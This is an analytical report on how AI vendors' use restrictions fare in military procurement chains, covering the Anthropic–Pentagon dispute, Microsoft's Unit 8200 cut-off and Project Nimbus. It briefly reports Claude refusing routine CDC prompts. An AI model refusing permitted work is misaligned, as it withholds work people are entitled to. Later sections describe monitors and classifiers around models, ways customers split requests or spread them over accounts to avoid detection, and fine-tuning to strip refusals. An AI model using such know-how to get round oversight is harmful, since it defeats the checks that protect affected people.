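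Both bills might also weaken vendors' control over what they deliver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to sections that would presume the government has "government purpose rights" in everything a contractor delivers. These rights let the government use material for its own purposes and share it with other contractors. A company that wanted to keep tighter control would have to prove its entitlement by clear and convincing evidence. If the final law applied this presumption to a commercial model installed on government computers, the model's use restrictions could be among the first terms to lose force. A model that the vendor only rents out over a network might not count as delivered.

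Neither bill was law in October. On 6 October the Chamber said the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions. On 15 October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved. A week later the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to add stronger limits.

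Separate bills have made less progress. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed barring federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. The amendment failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. An opponent argued that Congress had not yet worked out its general approach to AI. In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (2026), a bill on "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Pentagon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Only Liccardo's amendment directly addressed a company's freedom to refuse.

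### Contracts, statutes and vetoes

Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should answer these questions because procurement was never designed to answer them. A statute on military surveillance would go through public debate, bind every agency and supplier it covered, and stay in force until Congress changed it. A contract binds two parties, who may keep it secret and can amend it whenever they like. OpenAI and the Pentagon renegotiated their surveillance terms within days, under pressure from a consumer boycott and an open letter by employees. The public may have preferred the new terms, but the same process could have produced worse ones.

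Competition makes the problem worse. If one vendor insists on a limit, the Pentagon can look for another that does not, and Altman told OpenAI's staff he expected at least one rival to promise the government whatever it wanted. The administration is also cutting back the FAR's standard rules, so more depends on what each vendor negotiates. Tillipman's argument counts against Anthropic's approach as well as OpenAI's, because Anthropic's stricter limits also depend on a contract.

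Relying on legislation also has a weakness, because it may not pass. The fiscal 2027 bills cover weapons in some detail, but the provisions described above would not settle whether the military may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans. Until Congress settles that question, a contract may be the only limit beyond existing law, and that limit would disappear if the vendor dropped its restrictions while waiting for legislation.

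The government's strongest argument is that it needs a supply that won't be interrupted. NSPM-11 calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and it is reasonable to fear that a supplier might sever it. In 2022 SpaceX refused a Ukrainian request to activate its Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Congress has shown similar concern. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision in the fiscal 2026 act that reserves certain missile defence work for federal employees and the armed forces. The provision seems to respond to companies that wanted to own a missile shield and rent it to the Pentagon, which raised fears that they could shut it off.

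Procurement law already deals with this risk by requiring contractors to keep working during a dispute. That rule is fair when the dispute is about price, because the government can later pay the contractor what it owes. It works badly when the dispute is about a ban on surveillance, because the ban protects people outside the contract. If the agency was wrong, paying the contractor later doesn't help the people the agency watched.

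The continuity argument also justifies less than the administration has asked for. It supports a rule against sudden shutdowns, particularly of systems in use during combat. It gives the Pentagon much less reason to reject a restriction that both sides accept before delivery, because commanders can plan around it. A vendor could promise never to cut off a fielded system without, say, six months' notice, and still refuse to let anyone use it for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would know in advance which jobs needed another supplier. An "any lawful use" clause rules out this compromise because it removes the restriction along with the threat of a shutdown.

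## Sales through integrators and cloud companies

A vendor can promise the Pentagon six months' notice only if the two have a direct contract. Anthropic had no direct agreement with the Pentagon until July 2025. Before that, according to Fortune (2026), it offered its models through a partnership with Palantir that began in 2024. In a sale like that, Anthropic's usage policy reaches end users only through other companies' contracts.

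### The chain of contracts

In a typical classified sale, the developer licenses its model to a cloud company whose computers are cleared for secret data, an integrator builds the model into a product for the Pentagon, and a unit's analysts use that product. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform.

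A contract generally binds only its parties, so the developer's restriction binds later buyers only if each seller copies it into its contract with the next buyer. The public record for Claude shows only part of this chain of contracts.

| Contract | Terms on use | Who can enforce them | Who can observe the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with a platform partner such as Palantir | Anthropic's usage policy, with an addendum for government work | Anthropic, against the partner | Perhaps the partner; not Anthropic |
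| Cloud company with its customer | The cloud company's terms, plus any of the developer's that it copies | The cloud company | The cloud company can measure the volume of use, but may not know its purpose |
| Palantir with the Pentagon | Unpublished | Palantir and the Pentagon | The Pentagon, and Palantir if its staff support the system |
| None: the Pentagon directs the unit | Orders and department policy | Commanders | Commanders |

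Anthropic and the Pentagon give different accounts of how Anthropic's usage policy applied to the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the policy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, states that the department itself operated subject to it. In a March 2026 memorandum, Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", the company that deals directly with the government. By his account, the Pentagon knew about the limits but had not necessarily promised Anthropic anything. Palantir's contract with the Pentagon would help settle whether it had.

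If a military unit used Claude inside Palantir's software for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could complain to Palantir. Its claim would depend on whether Palantir had promised to make its customers follow Anthropic's policy or only to follow the policy in its own work. Palantir could complain to the Pentagon if their contract contained the ban, but it would have little reason to sue a major customer over another company's rule. Albergotti adds that Palantir, as a matter of principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology.

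Anthropic would struggle to bring a claim against the government without Palantir. The Contract Disputes Act allows claims only from companies that contract with the government, so a subcontractor normally has to ask the prime contractor to bring the claim for it. Avue, a software maker that sold subscriptions through a reseller called Carahsoft, tried to bring its own claim, accusing the Food and Drug Administration of breaking the software's licence. A board of contract appeals dismissed the claim because it saw no procurement contract between Avue and the agency. In 2024 the Federal Circuit revived the case, holding that Avue only had to make a non-frivolous allegation that it had such a contract for its claim to be heard. The court did not decide whether the contract existed.

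Procurement law is much better at passing the government's terms down to suppliers than at passing a supplier's terms up to the government. Prime contractors routinely have to copy the government's clauses, on cybersecurity for example, into their agreements with suppliers. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the ban on its products "into all current and future contracts" and gave them 180 days to remove the products from the department's systems. Anthropic had no comparable way to put its two limits into every contract under which the military used Claude.

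Some contractors use Claude without including it in what they sell. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports the Justice Department's position that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. In that case Anthropic is not a formal subcontractor. Its terms bind the contractor's programmers but not the military unit, which receives the finished software without the model.

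Terms can still influence an intermediary that takes them seriously. Albergotti describes contractors for federal law enforcement agencies who asked Anthropic to allow uses that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic refused to make an exception. The contractors evidently knew about the restriction and asked first, which is how pass-down is supposed to work. If a contractor had gone ahead without asking, Anthropic would have had much more trouble finding out.

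### Claude and the capture of Maduro

In early January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Albergotti, Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the operation because Palantir's platform included it. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was unclear exactly how they had used the model.

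Albergotti doubts that Claude mattered much to the raid. People at Palantir told him that language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of a customised application, often to search data or make the application easier to use. This is weak evidence about the raid because it comes from people at the company and describes applications in general. None of these accounts shows a breach of Anthropic's limits, since helping officials follow a raid is neither mass surveillance of Americans nor killing without a human decision.

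The argument that followed was about a question from Anthropic. The Journal's sources said that after the raid, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how Claude was used in the operation. A senior administration official gave a harsher version in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). The official said Anthropic had asked whether its software was used, and had implied by the way it asked that it "might not approve if it was".

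According to Albergotti's sources, the exchange took place during a regular check-in between Anthropic and Palantir. A senior Palantir executive "gathered" from it that Anthropic disapproved, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. In this account, the disapproval is the executive's inference, which a defence official relayed to the press.

Anthropic called that account false. It told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This denial does not rule out a technical conversation in which the raid came up. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the inquiry as routine, which fits the Journal's version better than it fits a flat denial that anyone asked.

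The court record is vaguer than the press reports. Michael said in a declaration of 17 March that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software, had questioned the use of Claude. The district court noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Both sides accepted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it penalised Anthropic, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

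The description of the software supplier in Michael's declaration fits Palantir, but it is less clear when the questioning took place. In his earlier memorandum, Michael placed it "during a time of active military operations", whereas press accounts put it after the raid. He might have meant the wider campaign around Venezuela or been describing the exchange loosely.

Two courts drew opposite conclusions from this part of the dispute. In August, the district court treated it as a single incident in which an employee only asked about a use, and held that asking "probing questions" does not make a supplier a potential adversary. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided in September under a different statute, describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority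 thought this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed, and counted it in favour of excluding the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November.

The Pentagon had a practical reason for alarm. Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work. On a podcast quoted by Ma, Michael recalled wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. Albergotti reports a similar worry among military planners, who feared they would rely on Palantir's product and learn during an operation that a supplier's rule forbade its use. A commander who has seen only Palantir's contract has reason to object to a condition in another company's contract.

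But this is also an argument for passing restrictions down openly. If Palantir's contract with the Pentagon had stated Anthropic's two limits and how to resolve doubts about them, planners would have known the limits before the raid, and Anthropic would have had a recognised way to ask what had happened. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model, so it depended on what Palantir or the Pentagon chose to tell it. Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation, but with so little information, it would have been just as hard for him to know whether an operation had broken them.

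### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud

When a cloud company sells a developer's model under the cloud company's own rules, the developer's policy may not apply to the customer. Anthropic at least got its platform partners to accept its policy.

In February 2025, Biesecker, Mednick and Burke of the Associated Press reported in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* that the Israeli military was getting OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Internal company data showed that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI systems in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the week of the October 2023 Hamas attack. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls and messages, which it transcribed and translated. Analysts could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems.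 The article did not show that an OpenAI model had chosen a target.

OpenAI answered that it had no partnership with Israel's military, which is consistent with the reporting because the military was Microsoft's customer. OpenAI also pointed to its usage policies, which prohibited customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Until January 2024, those policies had banned all "military and warfare" uses, but they were terms for OpenAI's own customers.

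In April 2024 Microsoft told The Intercept that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's usage policies would apply. The Israeli arrangement had the same structure, so Microsoft's terms very probably governed it too. Microsoft runs the Azure versions of OpenAI's models itself, and its documentation says that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts. OpenAI therefore seems to have had no contract with the Israeli users and no direct view of what they did.

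OpenAI could still have had a claim against Microsoft if their partnership agreement required Microsoft to impose equivalent restrictions, but the published parts of the agreement do not show whether it did. Microsoft enforced its own ban on mass surveillance in September 2025, when it withdrew certain services from an Israeli intelligence unit. That decision was Microsoft's to make, and if it had concluded that its terms allowed the work, OpenAI's stricter reading of its own policy would have made no difference to the unit.

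### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could withdraw those services because its contract allowed it to. Google and Amazon appear to have given up much of that freedom to withdraw in Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion agreement they signed in 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. That year, an Israeli finance ministry lawyer said publicly that the tender barred the companies from shutting off services in response to a boycott.

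In October 2025, Davies and Abraham described the terms in more detail in a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, showed that Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if it breaches their terms of service. Israel may use the services as it likes, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cut off a ministry would face financial penalties and legal action.

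The contract does include a duty to report, but the reports go to Israel. If a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a coded payment. The amount is based on the country's telephone code, so an order from the United States (+1) would require a payment of 1,000 shekels.

Biddle's reporting for The Intercept suggests that Google knew before it signed how little control it would have. An internal assessment warned that the company would see very little of how Israel used the service and could not restrict the kinds of information the government moved to it. Biddle had already reported in December 2024 that the project operated under adjusted terms of service instead of Google's general ones.

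Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and has denied that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no process for evading confidentiality duties attached to lawful orders. These statements do not directly contradict the leaked restriction on suspending service. A contract can include a policy but also a clause that overrides it by forbidding the company to act on it. In that case, Google could truthfully say that its policy applied but have no contractual right to cut off a ministry that broke it.

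The Nimbus terms would also make it harder for any outside developer whose model Google or Amazon resells to enforce its usage bans. Suppose a developer bans military surveillance, and the cloud company has agreed to suspend customers who break the ban. If an Israeli agency broke it, the cloud company would have to breach its contract with either the developer or Israel. It would probably breach the developer's, since Israel's includes penalties for interrupting the service.

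### What a clause would need

A developer that wants its restriction to apply throughout these chains has to start with the first buyer's contract. That contract should forbid the buyer to supply the model to anyone who has not accepted the restriction in writing, and require each later seller to impose the same condition. It should also make the restriction prevail over conflicting terms. A cloud company could not then include the model in a Nimbus-type contract unless the government agreed to an exception. In the Azure case, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to pass on at least OpenAI's rules, though Microsoft could have added its own.

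Copying the restriction into the final user's contract is not enough if only the integrator can enforce it and prefers not to. That contract should therefore name the developer as someone entitled to enforce the restriction. This is fairly simple in English law, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a third party enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. American courts also let intended beneficiaries enforce contracts, but a supplier suing the federal government has to show that the contracting officer knew the contract was meant to benefit the supplier. An express clause signed by that officer would be much better evidence than an inference from the circumstances. The developer's remedies against the government would still be weak, so it should also keep a right to act against the integrator, for example by refusing to supply new versions of the model.

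The developer also needs to hear about possible breaches. A clause could require the integrator to report the general purposes for which its customer uses the model, and to pass on any suspected violation within a fixed number of days. Secrecy makes this harder but not impossible. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, and some of its staff had personal clearances, so they could have received a classified report. The clause should also let the developer ask questions through a named official, so that nobody has to guess what a remark at a check-in meant. Military officials may resist giving a supplier details of operations, so an inspector general could receive the most sensitive reports instead. That would protect secrecy better, but the developer would have to rely on the government's own investigator to tell it whether anyone had broken its rule.

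Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* dates the emerging tension between the Pentagon and AI developers over the scope of permitted use to the last quarter of 2025. That autumn, according to the district court, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Contractors and subcontractors would then be passed a permission instead of a restriction. An integrator that has promised the Pentagon any lawful use of its product cannot also promise Anthropic to prevent the model in that product from being used for lawful surveillance. Before handing over the model, Anthropic would have to find out which promise the integrator had made.

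## What a vendor can see and stop after delivery

A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can look for breaches without waiting for an integrator to report them. As the customer controls more of the computers, the vendor sees less of how the model is used and is less able to stop a forbidden use.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the vendor can see | What the vendor can stop | Example |
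|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted commercial service | Requests and answers, usually through automatic filters | A single request or a whole account | The commercial version of Claude |
| Customer's private cloud storage | How much the customer stores and which services it uses, but not the contents | The subscription | Israeli military data on Microsoft's Azure |
| Model on a classified network | Only what the government shares, unless the contract provides for more | Often nothing, except delivery of the next model | Claude at the Pentagon |
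| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing | Llama in ChatBIT |

A hosted service gives the vendor the most control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. The safeguards can stop a forbidden request before the customer gets an answer, which a contract cannot do.

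A vendor can seldom tell from a request alone what it is for. An insurer investigating fraud and an intelligence unit might both ask for summaries of a hundred phone calls. An army could also divide a targeting job into small requests that each look harmless, or send its requests through a contractor's account.

A cloud company owns the computers that store its customers' files, but it usually promises not to open the files. Otherwise, hospitals and banks would be reluctant to hand over their records. The company can still see how much space a customer pays for, and it can close the account.

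A vendor can't see how customers use software that runs on their own machines. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged this about its own software in a statement about its work for Israel. A developer that publishes its model's weights may not even know who has them.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon was using Claude, but it could see almost nothing of what the Pentagon did with it. According to the district court's August 2026 ruling, Anthropic's only role in deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

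Anthropic also cannot update the model after delivery the way an ordinary software company can. To change the model's behaviour, it would have to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model on prompts that resemble real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, which has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or alter an answer. If an analyst asked Claude to build profiles of thousands of Americans, the monitor might record a high score without Anthropic learning of it. The court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's lack of visibility also helps explain why Amodei could not say whether Claude played any part in the strike on the school in Minab.

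These findings rest largely on declarations by Anthropic's executives, and the company had an interest in appearing powerless because the government had accused it of being a potential saboteur. But the government had an equally strong interest in proving the opposite, and it controlled the systems. Michael had written in March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In court the government offered no evidence for this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The findings are therefore fairly reliable for this deployment, although another vendor's contract could give that vendor more access.

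The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". A vendor does have some influence before delivery, because it can openly train the next model to refuse certain tasks, or it can decline to supply the model. Neither would change the model already in use, but a military that wants the newest version has to come back to the vendor.

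### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft enforced its ban on mass surveillance against an Israeli intelligence unit. This is the best-documented case of a vendor enforcing such a rule against a military customer.

Microsoft at first cleared the Israeli military. After press reports about the use of its technology in Gaza and protests by its own staff, it carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to find out more. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that these reviews, which included interviews with dozens of employees and checks of documents, had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Fortune noted that Microsoft neither named the firm nor provided its report.

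On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call made a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account. The system recorded millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and officers could replay them. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to prepare air strikes and identify targets. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit intended to store.

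Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. That is enough space for about 400 million hours of calls at 64 kilobits per second, a standard rate for phone audio. It could also hold drone video, satellite images or backups, so a vendor that sees only the total cannot tell what kind of data is stored.

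On 15 August Microsoft announced a second inquiry, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultant. The investigators studied Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on 25 September that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

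According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This is sensible for a vendor that won't open a customer's files, because the customer knows what is in them. The summary does not include the ministry's answer.

Both inquiries drew on material inside Microsoft, but only the second found a problem. Microsoft knew what to look for the second time, because the Guardian had made what the company called "additional and precise" allegations. Staff in Israel may also have known more than they told headquarters. The Israeli newspaper Globes, cited by The Decoder, reported that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used its systems. The May finding of "no evidence" therefore gave little assurance that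 the ministry had followed the rules.

Microsoft has good reason to refuse to look at customers' data. If it inspected a ministry's files for breaches of its terms, it could do the same to a newspaper or a hospital, and governments would have more reason to demand the results. But the refusal also prevents Microsoft from checking directly whether a customer is storing material from mass surveillance. In this case, the storage had reportedly gone on for about three years before people outside the company exposed it.

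### What the cut-off changed

Microsoft's action was narrow. The company continued to provide the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation, and to help protect Israel against cyberattacks. In a letter included in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), several rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the military and other Israeli government bodies.

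Microsoft also acted late, disabling the services 50 days after the August article. A Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, Israeli news outlets quoted unnamed military officials who said the unit had expected the cutoff, backed up its data and suffered no damage. The officials had reason to play down the effect, but their account is consistent with the Guardian's.

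Microsoft could have suspended the subscriptions in August while it investigated. This might have prevented the archive's transfer or at least slowed it. But the company would have cut off a military customer during a war because of a news report it had not yet checked, and a mistake could have disrupted legitimate work.

It is unclear where the surveillance work went. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to its request for comment. If the transfer took place, Microsoft's rule kept the recordings off its own servers but did not end the surveillance. Amazon might also be unable to follow Microsoft's example, because the leaked Nimbus terms forbid it to suspend Israel's access.

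The unit could also have moved its work to another Microsoft subscription. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, but the ministry still had others, and the company has not publicly explained how it would detect the unit's work resuming under one of them. A sudden rise in storage or transcription might reveal it, but a careful customer could spread the load over several accounts. The customer could also keep the recordings elsewhere and send only short extracts to Azure for translation, which would barely add to its storage there.

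### The controls of June 2026

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use*, reported that the company's factual findings had not changed since September. Its summary sets out five areas of work:

- a stronger review before it signs national security contracts
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from certain foreign governments
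- periodic reviews of its use policies, and of how they apply as a project or a political situation changes
- clearer guidance for employees on what customers may do and when to raise a concern
- more ways to report concerns, including a channel called Trusted Technology Review that accepts anonymous reports

The work on clearances addresses a problem particular to military customers. An employee in Israel might need an Israeli clearance to support a project, and secrecy rules could then keep the employee from describing it to managers in the United States. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the inquiry examined whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and several managers reportedly left too. Microsoft's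 summary does not mention these departures.

Most of the measures are meant to help Microsoft learn more from its own employees. This makes sense, because people with inside knowledge exposed the Unit 8200 archive after Microsoft's first review had missed it. But none of the measures lets Microsoft or an independent auditor inspect what a military customer stores, and employees can report only what they know. The contract review may be more useful, because Microsoft can ask about a project before coming to depend on the revenue, though a ministry could still describe an archive of intercepted calls as "data storage".

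Outsiders cannot properly judge the inquiry either. On 7 May, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and four other groups asked Microsoft to release the findings of its investigation. Microsoft published its own summary, which describes Covington's findings in a few sentences.

The summary also says that Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and denying others. This gave Microsoft a much better view, because it could consider the purpose of each request before helping. But no company could review millions of phone calls a day this way, and few armies would accept the delay for routine work.

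Enforcing the rule may also have reduced Microsoft's future influence. According to Globes, Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and the ministry wants a smaller Microsoft contract when the current one ends in late 2026. Microsoft would then mainly supply desktop software, which reveals far less about a customer's activities than cloud storage does.

### Refusals

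A vendor can also train the model to refuse certain tasks. Refusals can work even on a classified network, because they don't require the vendor to see how the model is used. But the model has only the text it is given, which often leaves out the facts that determine whether a use is forbidden. For example, a list of phone numbers does not show whether their owners are Americans, or whether a court has approved the search.

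Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The district court did not describe the prompts, but questions about how a disease spreads, which are routine for a public health agency, may look suspicious from a stranger. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC. The government later cited the episode against Anthropic, although nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

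A customer that holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, as researchers have tried to do with a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. If it doesn't have the weights, it can ask the vendor for a more compliant model. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published a document in which the Pentagon sought a version with "minimal refusal rates". The clause was in a contract update labelled P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, shows that OpenAI agreed to an update with that label.

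OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause was in the final contract. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had removed the language at OpenAI's request. But The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The documents don't show whether OpenAI accepted the clause, but even by OpenAI's account the Pentagon asked for it.

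The request for "minimal refusal rates" may have a legitimate purpose. Military staff regularly ask about explosives, malware and killing, and a model trained for the public might refuse much of their lawful work. But correct refusals also count as failures under that target. A better test would measure mistaken refusals and separately check whether the model still declines uses the contract forbids.

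### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI relies more heavily on its safety stack, the filters, monitors and access controls it runs around its model. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had kept "full discretion" over the stack in its Pentagon deployment and would not supply a model without safeguards. The model would run only in the cloud, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI said the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It argued that this protected those red lines better than the usage policies other companies mainly relied on.

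If the safety stack works as described, OpenAI has far more control than Anthropic had. A classifier could flag a request to track an American using purchased location data, and perhaps block it before the model answered. OpenAI could also change the classifier after delivery if analysts found a way round it.

The classifier would still have the same problem as a refusal, because the text of a request may not show whether the use is allowed. For example, a request for information about an American could be part of a lawful counterintelligence case. The classifier would be more useful for obvious breaches, such as a request to profile everyone who attended a protest, than for cases that depend on a secret court order.

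Vendor oversight also depends on who receives the alerts. Claude Gov's monitor shows that a safeguard can record risky prompts without sending the vendor any information. OpenAI employees with security clearances may be able to see alerts from its classifiers, but secrecy rules could prevent them from discussing the details with most colleagues. The contract also allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, as Biddle reported. They might notice a forbidden use there, but their main job is to help the military use the system. Like Microsoft's staff in Israel, they could be torn between helping the customer and reporting on it.

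OpenAI has given the public little evidence for checking its promise. The contract amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it before releasing the document. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this does not prove that OpenAI negotiated stronger oversight. Evans maintains that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. OpenAI could support this claim without revealing operations, for example by publishing how many requests its safeguards had blocked or by letting an outside expert with a security clearance test them.

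OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted by the district court. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and wrote the memo on the day the Pentagon cut ties with his company, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work. But he had recently negotiated with the same officials, and Anthropic's own monitor at the Pentagon could not intervene.

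In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI described its role more cautiously and accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The principles give government officials the main responsibility for oversight and mention audit logs and misuse classifiers as additional measures where the risk warrants them. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the principles cover OpenAI's existing work with the Pentagon. Because they apply to many customers, OpenAI may still have a clear view of that deployment, but the principles do not repeat February's promise of independent verification.

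Running a model only in the cloud is a stronger safeguard against some weapons than against surveillance. A drone that has lost its radio link could not reach a model in a data centre, which supports OpenAI's argument about fully autonomous weapons. Biddle cites a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones that used machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips. But a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle receive instructions from a cloud model. Surveillance needs no software on a weapon, because analysts can do it from an office.

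### Control that a government will accept

A vendor's discretion over its filters conflicts with Hegseth's January memorandum. It conflicts more sharply with President Trump's June memorandum against vendors disabling or blocking AI systems, because filters block some uses.

Google agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. Axios contrasted this with the discretion OpenAI says it keeps over its own filters. OpenAI's stated position is stronger, but the company would have to use that discretion against a major customer that could switch to another supplier. It could also gradually loosen its filters in response to complaints without breaking its promise, because it would still control them.

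SpaceX's conduct in Ukraine shows why a military might worry. The company runs the Starlink network itself, so it can refuse or limit service without a court order or access to the customer's computers. In February 2023, the year after it refused coverage near Crimea, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said SpaceX had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of the service to control drones. SpaceX had much more direct control over Starlink than Anthropic could have over Claude on a classified network. That control was also crude, because refusing coverage in an area affects medics and evacuation teams there as well as attack drones.

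A contract could let a vendor see possible breaches without giving it the power to switch the system off. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores and cannot interfere with the model. The Pentagon could let an inspector general, or a vendor's cleared staff, review the scores and the prompts that produced the highest ones. Commanders would not need to worry about a refusal during an operation, and the June memorandum's rule against disabling a system would not obviously forbid such a review. The vendor could raise a suspected breach at once and take it into account before supplying the next model.

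The reviewers would often learn of a breach only after the surveillance or strike had happened. They would also need scores designed around the contract's limits, since a general measure of risk might rank a question about explosives above a search through Americans' travel records. The Pentagon would also have to agree to the arrangement, which seems unlikely while it is asking vendors to drop the limits the reviewers would check.

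## When a vendor refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

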